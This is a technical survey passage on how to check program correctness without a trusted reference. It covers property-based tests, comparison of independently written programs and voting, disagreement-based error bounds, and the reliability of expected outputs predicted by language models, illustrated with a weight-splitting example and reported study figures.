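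With DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode, the system wrote at least one valid test for 98 of 100 methods. A test counted as valid if it ran and the latest version of the program passed it, so the figure depends on that version being correct. Two people therefore inspected one test for each method by hand. They judged 89 correct and 8 incorrect, and could not decide on the other 3. The incorrect tests mostly had faulty code or a relation that failed for unusual inputs.

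They also tried the system on 50 real bugs that human-written tests had already exposed. It found 22, while the same model without the system found 7. Many of the missed bugs were in code whose purpose the model could not infer from the method alone. Without the filter, the system found 24 bugs, but the share of false alarms rose from 5.5% to 9.4%. The filter relies on the original program being mostly right, so when it isn't, the filter can discard the test that would show this.

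#### How often a failure is a real bug

In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz and DeVoe (2025) describe an agent that reads Python code and its documentation, proposes properties, tests them and reports likely bugs. Of the reports they reviewed manually, 56% were valid. They then ranked the reports by a set of criteria, and 86% of the 21 highest-ranked ones were valid.

Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with a newer model, Claude Opus 5, on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They sampled 30 failures from its final tests, and only 9 came from real bugs. Of 30 failures sampled from a simpler tool, which never runs its own tests, 4 came from real bugs. These samples are too small to show that the agent is better, but in both, most failures came from wrong tests.

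Most test failures can be false alarms even when most of the tests are correct. Suppose 90 of 100 tests are correct and 10 are wrong, and the program has bugs that 3 of the correct tests expose. If all 10 wrong tests fail, there are 13 failures, and only 3 come from bugs. The share of false alarms grows as the program gets better, so a verifier should check the property behind a failed test before rejecting the program.

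Such reading can produce reliable reports. In a longer search for bugs, Naziri and colleagues used a model to filter the failures, then read and reproduced each remaining one themselves before reporting it. Of 180 reports, maintainers have confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and the rest are pending. Other people had independently reported 44 of the confirmed bugs. The 180 reports included 156 bugs that produced wrong results without a crash or a hang, which an implicit oracle would have missed.

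In a sample of the agent's tests, 78% of the properties appeared in the program's documentation and 14% in its code. About 21% of the tests were metamorphic. For example, according to the manual for a job scheduler, a line starting with "@weekly" means the same as one starting with "0 0 * * 0", so a test can check that the two behave the same. The agent could rely on such statements because these programs are well documented. For a new task with a one-paragraph specification, the model has to derive the relations itself.

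#### How many planted faults the tests catch

Jing and colleagues planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked models to write property-based tests from the documentation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, 83.4% on average, and the weakest model found 42.1%. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%. It found only 39.3% without instructions to use properties and cover the whole specification, mostly because it stopped after the first bug in each problem. The researchers chose bugs that a property can expose, so these figures don't measure how many bugs such tests would find in ordinary software.

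In a sample of failures, most came from the inputs rather than the properties. In 31% of them, the test discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31%, the generator's range was too narrow to include them. The merging test above would also miss the bug if its generator never produced more than four weights, because the greedy program splits every such list correctly.

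## Comparing several programs when none is known to be right

A verifier that has no trusted program, such as a slow exhaustive one, can have several people or models write programs from the same specification, run them all on the same inputs and compare the outputs. If two programs give different outputs for an input that has only one correct output, at least one of them is wrong. If all the programs agree, they may still share an error.

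The verifier has to compare a value that must be the same for every correct program. When the weights 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4 are split into two groups, the smallest possible difference between the totals is 2, but two splits achieve it: 9 + 8 against 6 + 5 + 4, and 9 + 6 against 8 + 5 + 4. Two correct programs may print different splits, so the verifier should compare the difference in totals that each program finds.

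In 1981 Martin Davis and Elaine Weyuker introduced the term "pseudo-oracle" for a second program, written independently from the same specification, whose outputs a tester can compare with the candidate's. A pseudo-oracle may have bugs too, so when the programs disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong.

N-version programming, which Algirdas Avizienis and Liming Chen proposed in the late 1970s, applies the same idea to systems in use. Several programs receive the same inputs, and a voter passes on the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes systems with only two programs, which can detect an error but not outvote it. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red when the programs disagree. A red signal is safe whichever program is wrong, but a verifier who must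 accept or reject an answer rarely has a comparably safe option.

Writing *N* versions of a program costs about *N* times as much as writing one, and N-version programming stayed mostly within safety-critical work (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming*, 2026). Language models have made extra versions cheap, so people are trying the method again.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

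The case for voting rests on the assumption that programs fail independently, meaning that when one program fails on an input, another is no more likely to fail on it. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million.

Knight and Leveson tested this assumption with 27 programs, nine by students at the University of Virginia and eighteen by students at the University of California, Irvine. Each program performed a task from an aerospace company: it read simulated radar reflections, evaluated fifteen conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students all worked from one specification, which the researchers had revised after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random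 tests, since a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

The researchers then ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results for each input with those of a 28th program, which had already undergone several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the inputs.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual failure rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of these inputs.

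Some of the shared faults came from incomplete reasoning about geometry. Programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by computing the angle at one of the points. The angle is 0° or 180° if the points are in line, but more than one student tested for only one of these values. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37 of the same inputs. About half of the faults involved two or more programs, and in the researchers' preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared at both universities.

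Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on no others. Each program then fails on 1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.01% of inputs, but here they both fail on 0.5%, fifty times as often.

Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for a vote among three. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have made failures several hundred times rarer.

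Avizienis and his former students argued that a stricter development process would have prevented most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that no experiment had shown this. They also cited a NASA study of twenty programs, developed with a method close to the one their critics recommended, which also found that failures were not independent.

Mark Joseph, one of the critics, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of the programs failed, even if their outputs differed. A voter passes on a wrong output, he noted, only if the failing programs produce similar wrong outputs. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of a system in use, such as one flying an aircraft, but a verifier benefits when two wrong outputs differ, because the disagreement reveals an error. For a verifier, the 1,255 inputs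 are therefore an upper limit on how often these programs shared an error.

### Programs written by language models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a similar test on programs written by twelve language models. They used 224 programming-contest problems, five programming languages and three styles of prompt, with five programs for each combination. They discarded the 41% of programs that failed at least one of three basic tests.

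For each pair of remaining programs, the researchers compared the number of tests that both failed with the number expected by chance. If two programs fail *F*₁ and *F*₂ of *T* tests, the expected overlap is *F*₁*F*₂/*T*. Two programs that each fail 2 of 10 tests should share 0.4 failures on average. If they fail the same two tests, the overlap is three standard deviations above the expected value, the highest possible with ten tests.

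The average score was 2.04 on the ten ordinary tests for each problem and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input the problem allows. Part of that increase comes from having about twice as many edge cases, since the highest possible score grows with the number of tests. Still, when two programs were both faulty, they mostly failed on the same inputs.

Stronger models failed in less similar ways than weaker ones. The average score was 2.40 for a pair of weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-v2, and 0.80 for GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Inspection of the faulty programs suggests that this is because weak models make the same simple mistakes as each other, such as using a method that is too slow for large inputs. In one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models produced none. But programs from the same strong model still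 tended to fail on the same tests, so a verifier who gets five programs from one good model has much less evidence than five independent programs would provide.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much of the benefit of independent voting remained. Votes among five programs from different models achieved 44% of it, compared with 24% for five programs from one model. Changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all, even when the prompt asked for an unconventional solution. Mixing models lowers reliability if one of them is much better than the rest. The best pair reached a reliability of 0.97, slightly below the 0.98 of GPT-OSS-120B alone.

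Programs can also fail on different tests for the same reason. In one problem, 34 faulty programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests, but most made the same mistake: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the values were arranged in it. This is less serious for a verifier because programs that fail on different inputs disagree on those inputs.

The study probably overstates the danger for checking, because Nogueira and colleagues counted every test that both programs failed, even when the wrong outputs differed. But they removed 824 of the 1,651 problems in the original collection because too many programs failed most of the tests, and these are the tasks on which a verifier most needs help. They also did not test the largest frontier models, so it is unclear whether the trend towards less similar failures continues.

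### What agreement is worth

How much a verifier can trust agreement between programs depends on how often the programs are right and how their wrong outputs are distributed. Suppose two programs each independently have a 30% chance of being right on some input. Both are right with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and both are wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

If the wrong outputs spread evenly over ten values, two wrong programs give the same one a tenth of the time, so they agree on a wrong output with probability 0.049. The chance that an agreed output is correct is then

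0.09 / (0.09 + 0.049) ≈ 65%.

Agreement has more than doubled the verifier's confidence, from 30% to 65%. But now suppose that half of all wrong outputs are one popular mistake and the rest spread evenly over the other nine values. Two wrong programs then agree with probability 0.5² + 9 × (0.5/9)² ≈ 0.28, and the chance that an agreed output is correct falls to

0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49 × 0.28) ≈ 40%.

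The same calculation for other success rates gives these results:

| Chance that each program is right | Agreed output is correct if wrong outputs spread evenly | Agreed output is correct if half are one popular mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 4% |
| 30% | 65% | 40% |
| 50% | 91% | 78% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Agreement is most reliable when each program is already likely to be right. When each is right only 10% of the time, a shared mistake can make the output they agree on less likely to be right than a single program's output.

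Adding programs doesn't always help either. With a 30% success rate and evenly spread mistakes, an output that three programs agree on is correct 89% of the time. If half of the mistakes give the same wrong output, the figure is 38%, slightly lower than for two programs. That wrong output makes up 35% of all outputs and the correct one only 30%, so the wrong output becomes more likely to win as more programs vote.

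Agreement is also weaker evidence when few outputs are possible. If a program prints only "yes" or "no", each input has just one wrong output, so two programs that are both wrong on an input always agree. At a success rate of 30%, an agreed answer would be correct only 16% of the time. The verifier should therefore have the programs print as much detail as it can compare, such as the smallest difference a split can achieve instead of whether a balanced split exists.

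For the weights, using the greedy method is a common mistake. Suppose a model writes four programs, and three of them are greedy. Given 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, the greedy ones each print 4 and the fourth prints 0. A verifier who follows the majority will reject the only correct program. If the verifier also has the programs print their splits, the fourth program's balanced split proves the other three wrong.

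### Choosing a program by agreement

Systems that generate many programs for a task often use agreement to choose which one to submit. CodeT, a method from 2022, had a language model write both programs and tests, with each test containing an input and an expected output. It grouped programs that passed exactly the same tests, then scored each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they passed. It then chose a program from the group with the highest score.

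Suppose CodeT has the three greedy programs, the correct program and six tests with correct expected outputs. If the greedy programs pass four tests, their group scores 3 × 4 = 12 and the correct program scores 1 × 6 = 6, so CodeT chooses a greedy program. If the tests are harder and the greedy programs pass only one, their group scores 3 and CodeT chooses the correct program. A minority can therefore win if the majority fails enough tests, but the model also writes the expected outputs and may get them wrong, for example by writing 4 where the answer is 0.

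Menet, Hersche and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation*, interpret CodeT and several similar methods as estimates of the probability a model assigns to a behaviour. A model can write the greedy method in many ways, with different variable names and loops. Each text may be improbable, but their probabilities add up. Running the programs shows which ones behave alike, so the verifier can count behaviours instead of texts. Even a perfect estimate only recovers the model's own probabilities, so it will favour the greedy method if the model writes some form of it three times out of four.

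Exact grouping also makes the estimate noisy. Two programs that behave alike on 90% of possible tests will match on all ten random tests only about 35% of the time, so whether they share a group often depends on which tests were drawn. Menet and colleagues prove that counting partial matches gives a less noisy estimate, and it usually led to better choices in their experiments.

In one experiment, GPT-OSS-120B wrote ten programs and ten sets of tests for each of 143 quantum-programming tasks. The table shows how often the chosen program was right.

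| How the program was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% |
| From the largest group of programs with the same test results | 47.7% |
| By CodeT's rule | 51.3% |
| By CodeT's rule, counting partial matches | 54.1% |
| By the share of the model's tests that it passed | 54.1% |

Choosing a program by agreement alone worked better than choosing at random, but the tests helped more. Once the method used the tests fully, agreement added nothing. On a set of harder tasks that use many software libraries, with the same model, CodeT's rule solved 37.3% and random choice solved 37.2%.

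An unclear specification limits all such methods. Menet and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-235B, revise its programs over ten rounds, using either the benchmark's tests or tests it wrote itself. On the tasks with many libraries, its final score was 31 percentage points lower with its own tests than with the benchmark's. On LeetCode problems, whose statements usually include example inputs and outputs, the gap was about zero.

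Differences in the programs' behavior gave some warning of this problem. Menet and colleagues estimated the gap from how often the programs of the last few rounds behaved differently. Their estimate was 27 points for the tasks with many libraries and 12 for the quantum-programming tasks, where the actual gap was 16. Both estimates are too low, perhaps because programs based on the same misreading of a task behave the same way. A verifier could still ask whoever set the task what they meant when the estimate is high.

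### A lower limit on the error rate

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026), in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, derive a guarantee from disagreement. They define a model's incoherence on a task as the probability that two programs it writes independently will give different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. If every input has one correct output, then

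incoherence ≤ 2 × error.

Two programs can differ on an input only if at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities that each is wrong, which is twice the model's error rate. So if two programs differ on 40% of inputs, the model's programs are wrong at least 20% of the time.

Incoherence sets no matching upper limit on error. If a model always writes the greedy method, its incoherence is 0, but its error on 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 is 100%. If it writes the greedy method three times out of four and a correct program otherwise, two of its programs give different answers on this list with probability 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5%. By the inequality, the error must then be at least 18.75%, but the actual error is 75%.

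Testing more programs on more inputs makes the estimate of incoherence more certain, but it still doesn't set an upper limit on the error. For example, if a verifier repeatedly draws two new programs and a random input, and finds no disagreement in 299 trials, the incoherence is at most 1% with 95% confidence, but the error could be much higher.

Valentin and colleagues had sixteen models each write ten programs for every task in MBPP and HumanEval, two collections of short Python problems, and ran the programs on 1,000 generated inputs per task. Among the tasks where a model made errors, its programs disagreed with each other on 69% in MBPP and 66% in HumanEval. On MBPP tasks where the programs showed no disagreement, the average error was still 19%, compared with 30% over all MBPP tasks. On HumanEval, it was 5%, compared with 11%.

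In a separate test with GPT-4o, comparing two programs per task detected 40% of the MBPP tasks with errors, ten detected 72%, and fifty detected 81%. The last increase required five times as many programs. Generating the programs with more randomness also helped, because the model then made the same mistake less consistently.

Valentin and colleagues report no false alarms, which follows from their definitions. If the model never makes an error on a task, its programs can't disagree. This guarantee fails when a task permits several correct outputs or when some inputs are invalid.

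Ranking the sixteen models by incoherence also gave nearly the same order as ranking them by true success rate, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on both collections. Incoherence may be useful for comparing models on tasks that nobody has solved. That doesn't make it a reliable check of a single answer, since a model can rank well and still repeat a mistake on a particular task.

### Distrusting the majority

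Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs*, compare programs in a way that gives up on majority voting. Their system, TrickCatcher, looks for bugs in a program that already passes the available tests. It works in these steps:

1. A language model reads the specification and the candidate program, and repairs the program if it finds a bug. Repeating this produces several variants.
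2. TrickCatcher discards the variants that fail the available tests.
3. The model writes a generator of valid inputs, and TrickCatcher runs the candidate and the variants on them.
4. If any variant's output differs from the candidate's, TrickCatcher takes the most frequent differing output as the expected output.

The last step ignores the variants that agree with the candidate, however many there are. Their agreement is little evidence that the candidate is correct, because the model starts from the candidate's code and may copy its bug. Suppose the candidate is greedy, and of TrickCatcher's six variants, four are still greedy and two are correct. On the input 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, a majority vote would accept the candidate's output of 4, but TrickCatcher takes the correct variants' 0 as the expected output and reports a bug.

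With this rule, any disagreement counts against the candidate. If the candidate is correct and one of the six variants is greedy, TrickCatcher takes 4 as the expected output and wrongly rejects the candidate. More variants make this error more likely. On correct programs, TrickCatcher produced an average of 2.6 wrong expected outputs per 100 inputs with two variants, and 5.0 with ten. For a rival method that uses majority voting, the average fell from 14.0 to 1.7.

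The rule did better than voting on programs with bugs. Liu and colleagues tested both on faulty C++ programs, changing only how the expected output was chosen. With ten variants, the rule raised the share of reported failures that were real from 48% to 59%. It also raised recall, which measures how often the tests catch a bug, from 16% to 22%. The complete system reached 70% and 29%. All these figures were obtained with GPT-3.5. On another collection, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3, did better on both measures.

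TrickCatcher suits a verifier who can investigate each reported failure, because a report includes the input and a suggested output. It suits an automatic grader less well, because some suggested outputs are wrong and nobody checks them.

### When most attempts are wrong

On a hard task, most of the programs a model writes may be wrong, and the output with the most votes may well come from a mistake that many of them share. Test builders largely avoid this problem when they vote among human solutions that an online judge has already accepted, but a verifier has no such solutions for an unsolved task.

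Even in this situation, disagreement can show that most attempts are wrong. The inequality of Valentin and colleagues can't show this, because half of the incoherence is never more than 50%, but a stronger limit applies on a single input. If programs are right with probability *p*, two of them agree on the correct output with probability *p*², so the total probability of agreement is at least *p*². In the earlier example with evenly spread mistakes, two programs agree 13.9% of the time. Then *p* can't exceed √0.139, or about 37%, so at least about 63% of the programs are wrong on that input; the true figure is 70%. A verifier that sees outputs this scattered shouldn't trust any of them without further evidence.

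A wrong program can also help expose bugs in another program. Among the TrickCatcher variants that gave a correct expected output for some real bug, 23% in one collection and 15% in another were wrong on other inputs. Two programs with different bugs give different outputs wherever only one of them fails, so the verifier can find errors even when no program is right on every input.

When programs disagree, the verifier needs another way to decide which is right. For the weights, it can run the slow program on a short list where the programs differ, or compare the splits they print for a long one. One good program among a thousand is then enough to refute the other 999, but if all of them miss the best split, the comparison won't reveal the error.

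## Asking a model for the expected output

When programs disagree, or the verifier has only one, it can ask a language model what the right output is. The model reads the specification and writes tests like this one:

```python
assert smallest_difference([8, 7, 6, 5, 4]) == 0
```

The expected output in this test, 0, is the model's prediction, and the model could also have predicted 4. Running the test looks objective because the program either prints 0 or doesn't, but the result only shows whether the program matches that prediction.

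### When a prediction is easier than a program

A program for the weights has to work on every list, but a test needs the answer for only one, so the model can use any shortcut that works for that list. Here the weights total 30 and 8 + 7 is half of that, so the answer is 0. A model might notice this even if it would write the greedy method when asked for a program.

The advantage shrinks as the lists get longer. If a model does not find a balanced split of 20 weights right away, it would have to work through as many as 524,288 splits in its answer. The slow program does this in a fraction of a second. So when an answer takes a lot of computation, writing a program can be easier than predicting its output, because the computer carries out the steps.

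A model that finds no shortcut may also work out the expected output using the same method it would have programmed. If it applies the greedy method by hand, it predicts the greedy program's output, so the test can't show that the method is wrong.

Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, describe a related trade-off between finding inputs that expose faults and predicting the correct outputs for them. In their example, a function must return the next palindrome after a given number, and a faulty version is right only for multiples of 10. A test with input 120 and output 121 is correct but doesn't expose the fault, while one with input 123 and output 131 does. Inputs that expose faults are often unusual cases whose outputs are harder to predict. Among models without special training, those that were better at finding such inputs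 were often worse at predicting their outputs.

The same happens with the weights. For 3, 2 and 1 the answer is obviously 0, but the greedy program also gets it right. The greedy program fails on 9, 8, 6, 5 and 4, but to predict the correct answer, 2, the model has to find a better split and rule out a difference of 0.

### How often the predicted outputs are right

Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Nexus*, had GPT-4.1-nano write complete tests from the problem descriptions in seven collections of programming tasks. They inspected each faulty test by hand to see whether the input was invalid or the expected output was wrong. On six of the collections, 80% to 91% of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output. The samples may have been small, since HumanEval's figure of 88.89% is what 8 tests out of 9 would give, but wrong outputs were more common than invalid inputs in every collection.

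They also tested a stronger model, GPT-4.1-mini, which predicted the right output for a given input 80% of the time on HumanEval's short functions, 46% on LiveCodeBench's contest problems and 20% on ULT, a collection made for evaluating test generation. Each task had 20 inputs, and the model got all 20 right on 27% of HumanEval tasks and 5% of LiveCodeBench tasks.

Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, had four models from 2024 write tests for short Python problems. When GPT-4o wrote ten tests for each of the easy problems in HumanEval, 97.6% of the inputs were valid and 89.8% of the outputs were right, but all the outputs were right for only 59.2% of the problems. GPT-4o's first program was right more often, for 87.8% of the problems, as judged by an extended set of tests.

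Asking for more tests made them less accurate, because the model added more unusual cases:

| Tests per HumanEval problem | Valid inputs | Correct outputs | Problems with every output correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97.6% | 89.8% | 59.2% |
| 15 | 97.9% | 88.9% | 52.4% |
| 20 | 98.1% | 86.0% | 48.2% |

If the errors were independent, with each output right 86% of the time, all twenty would be right for about 5% of the problems, not the 48% in the last column. The wrong outputs must therefore be concentrated in certain problems, presumably those that are hard for the model or that it misinterprets. On those problems, a verifier can't assume that only one or two of the tests are wrong.

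### Tests that pass the model's own wrong programs

If a model makes an arithmetic mistake in a test, a correct program fails it, and most wrong programs probably do too. But if the model misunderstands the task, it can make the same error in both the test and its program, so the wrong program passes.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Triangle*, looked for this effect on 200 problems from AtCoder's beginner contests. Models including DeepSeek-V3 and QwQ-32B wrote a program for each problem, and the researchers ran it on three sets of tests:

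- the official tests;
- tests in which the model had written both the inputs and the expected outputs;
- tests in which the model had generated random inputs and a correct solution had supplied the outputs.

The pass rate on the models' own tests was up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When the expected outputs came from a correct solution instead, the difference was at most 5%. This suggests that the models' expected outputs caused most of the false acceptances, although the two sets of tests also had different inputs. For some of the hardest problems, a model never wrote a correct program, but some of its wrong programs passed all of its own tests.

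The models' tests caught some of their errors, since not every program passed. A failure on a self-written test can therefore be informative, but a pass is weak evidence that the program is correct. Asking the model to review the tests helps only partly. QwQ-32B correctly judged up to 90% of the official tests, but when models judged their own tests, most of their mistakes were approving wrong ones.

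Zhang and colleagues also wanted to measure how well the models' tests separate right programs from wrong ones. They computed the expected outputs with the official solutions because most of the tests would otherwise have been incorrect, but a verifier that has no solution can't do this.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Wrong expected outputs are especially harmful when a model uses its tests to repair its own programs. Chen and colleagues describe a HumanEval problem that GPT-4o had solved. In one of its own tests, GPT-4o had predicted an output of 1 when the right output was 4. When it was told that the program had failed, it changed the correct program to a wrong one.

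This happened often enough to lower the overall results. The table shows the share of HumanEval problems that two models solved before and after two rounds of repair. In each round, the model saw a failed test's input, expected output and actual output.

| Model | First program | After repair with its own tests | After repair with the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.4% | 92.1% |
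| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 79.3% | 94.5% |

The models could repair programs when the expected outputs were right. With their own tests, they did more harm than good.

The same kind of feedback can help on harder problems. With feedback only on whether its program had passed, GPT-4o improved from 33.1% to 41.1% on LiveCodeBench's medium problems after one round of repair. On the hard problems, its success rate stayed at 6.0%, and none of the other three models improved overall.

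Wrong tests do less damage when most programs are wrong, because most of the programs they reject are wrong anyway. A high rate of correct rejections on hard tasks is therefore poor evidence that the expected outputs are right, as with the slow programs in ALGO.

#### Recent models on real projects

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested more recent models on changes to 140 open-source Python projects. Each specification describes a change the developers once made, and the developers' own tests, hidden from the models, determine whether new code is correct. In one experiment, four models wrote tests from the specification alone, with eight sets of tests for one change in each project. The researchers ran these tests on the developers' correct program and on incorrect programs for the same change.

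| Model | Test sets that the correct program passed | Wrong programs that the tests rejected | Projects with wrong programs to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% | 20 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% | 10 |

Even with the best of the four, a correct program failed at least one test 44% of the time. One bad test is enough to make a correct program fail the whole set. Some of these failures may come from tests that require details the specification leaves open, rather than from wrong predictions.

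The rejection rates for wrong programs are much less certain because they come from only 7 to 20 projects. For Fable 5, the 95% interval runs from 1% to 29%. The figures don't show which model writes the best tests, but they show why both rejection rates matter for a verifier. GPT-5.6's tests rejected about half of the wrong programs, but they weren't useful because they also rejected the correct program 70% of the time.

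### Tests written from the code they check

The tests discussed so far come from a specification. When a project has little documentation, or the developer wants to protect existing behaviour, the model may write tests from the code itself. If the code is the greedy program, the model can run it on 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 and record its wrong output, 4, as the expected output. The test then passes despite the bug, and fails once someone fixes the program.

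In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often this happens. They took 145 changes developers had made to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python libraries, and planted small faults in the new code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but that some test could expose. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the code before the change and the faulty code after it, and had it write a test for the changed lines, with up to six turns to make the test pass.

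The researchers then ran each test on the faulty code and on the original code without the fault:

| On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests, depending on the library |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | 8.4% to 16.9% |
| Fails | Passes | 2.4% to 4.8% |
| Passes | Passes | 41.4% to 69.5% |
| Fails | Fails | 15.9% to 37.0% |

Tests in the first row, which enforce the fault, were 3.5 to 6.5 times as common as those in the second, which reveal it. In SciPy, for example, one planted fault reversed a check for a missing optimiser, so that an ordinary call raised an error, and the model's test required that error.

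Many tools make this worse by keeping a generated test only if it passes on the current code, which discards any test that reveals a fault in that code. Charoosaei and colleagues counted failing tests as well. The usual rule would have removed every test in the second row.

The study also followed the tests that enforced a fault through later changes to the libraries. At the end of the period studied, 83% to 91% still passed only on faulty code. Most of the others dropped out because developers had rewritten the lines containing the fault. A developer who later fixes such a fault will see the test fail and may conclude that the fix is wrong.

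These results come from one small model and artificial faults, and the model was supposed to write tests that pass. They don't show how often a model would copy a fault if asked to look for bugs. But Charoosaei and colleagues cite an earlier study of short functions in which tests generated from faulty code found about 14% of faults, down from 25%.

Prasad and colleagues found that when the code is hidden and the model sees only the task description, it has too little information to choose inputs that expose a particular program's faults. A verifier could instead show the code when asking for inputs and hide it when asking for the expected outputs. The outputs would still be predictions, but the model couldn't copy them from the program.

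Even a model that has both the specification and the code rarely writes tests that distinguish correct code from incorrect code. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models review pairs of programs written for the same request, one correct and one incorrect, judging each program separately. The models could write and run their own tests. The correct program passed these tests and the incorrect one failed them in only 1.8% to 12.8% of the pairs, depending on the model.

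### Revising expected outputs by running a program

Nexus, the system that Huang and colleagues built, tries to correct the expected outputs before anyone uses them. It works in these steps:

1. A model predicts an output for each input.
2. Four copies of the model with different instructions criticise the predictions. One compares them with the specification, one looks for unusual cases, one checks general properties and one works through a likely algorithm by hand. A fifth copy combines their comments into a revised set.
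3. The model writes a program from the task description, and Nexus runs the tests on it.
4. If a test fails, the model sees the program and the error message and revises the expected output. Nexus repeats this up to five times, until the test passes.

The table shows the share of correct outputs with GPT-4.1-mini. HumanEval-Pro is a harder version of HumanEval, and TestEval is another collection for evaluating tests.

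| Collection | First prediction | After discussion | After running and revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 80.2% | 91.7% | 93.7% |
| HumanEval-Pro | 61.5% | 76.0% | 79.5% |
| TestEval | 55.2% | 59.1% | 80.9% |
| LiveCodeBench | 45.6% | 45.4% | 56.7% |
| ULT | 19.5% | 21.8% | 23.2% |

Discussion gave most of the improvement on HumanEval, but on LiveCodeBench the whole gain came from running the program. Apparently the model could often write a program whose outputs it couldn't predict. That fits the case of 20 weights, where a short program does what the model can't do in writing.

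Nexus checks predicted outputs against the program that the model writes in the third step. Suppose the first prediction for 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 is 0, but the model then writes the greedy program. The test fails even though it is correct, and the model may "correct" the 0 to 4. If the first prediction is 4, the test passes and Nexus treats the prediction as probably right. After enough revisions, most of the expected outputs agree with the program, so they are little more than the outputs of a second program by the same model. As the previous section explained, such a program may well share the candidate's error.

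The model writes the program from the documentation, so the program can repeat the model's misreading of the task. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the program may be wrong, but they describe it as a source of truth independent of the documentation. The revision step should help most on tasks that the model can program but whose outputs it can't work out without running code. If the model can't solve the task, there is no reason to expect its program to correct the tests.

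The published averages don't separate these two cases, but most tasks in the harder collections still had at least one wrong output. With Nexus, GPT-4.1-mini got all 20 outputs right on 66% of the HumanEval tasks, 17% of the LiveCodeBench tasks and 6% of the ULT tasks. When the model used the tests to repair faulty programs, its success rate rose from 28% to 69% on HumanEval but only from 16% to 19% on LiveCodeBench.

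Huang and colleagues also report that tests from Nexus found 95% of the faulty programs for HumanEval, compared with 60% for the model's first predictions. That figure counts only tests with a correct expected output. A verifier wouldn't be able to identify those tests, and tests with a wrong expected output would also reject correct programs.

#### Repair without an expected output

Chen and colleagues tried removing the prediction. The model is given an input and the values of the program's variables after each block of code, but no expected output and no verdict. It has to decide whether the program is doing what the specification requires.

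This avoided most of the damage from wrong tests. GPT-4o's success rate on the short problems of MBPP rose from 76.5% to 79.1% after two rounds, while repair with its own detailed test results left it at 76.5%. On LiveCodeBench the rate rose from 46.0% to 47.6%, but all of the gain was on easy and medium problems, and the rate on hard ones stayed at 6.0%. Even with accurate information from execution about what the program did, the model still has to know the correct behavior.

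### Training a model to write better tests

Another approach is to train the model on tests with known outputs. Prasad and colleagues call theirs UTGen, and create the training data from programming problems that already have solutions:

1. A language model introduces an error into the correct solution.
2. The model proposes several inputs, and the system runs both programs on them.
3. The system keeps the inputs on which the outputs differ, and takes the correct solution's output as the expected output.
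4. The model writes an explanation of why that output is right.

The system then trains the model to produce the input, the explanation and the expected output from only the task description and the faulty program. For the weights, a training example might pair the greedy program with the list 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, an explanation that mentions 8 + 7 = 15, and the output 0. The list 3, 2 and 1 wouldn't qualify, because both programs print 0.

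The training addresses the trade-off by rewarding tests that both reveal errors and are correct. Prasad and colleagues report that the trained models produced such tests up to 7.6 percentage points more often than models that had only received instructions.

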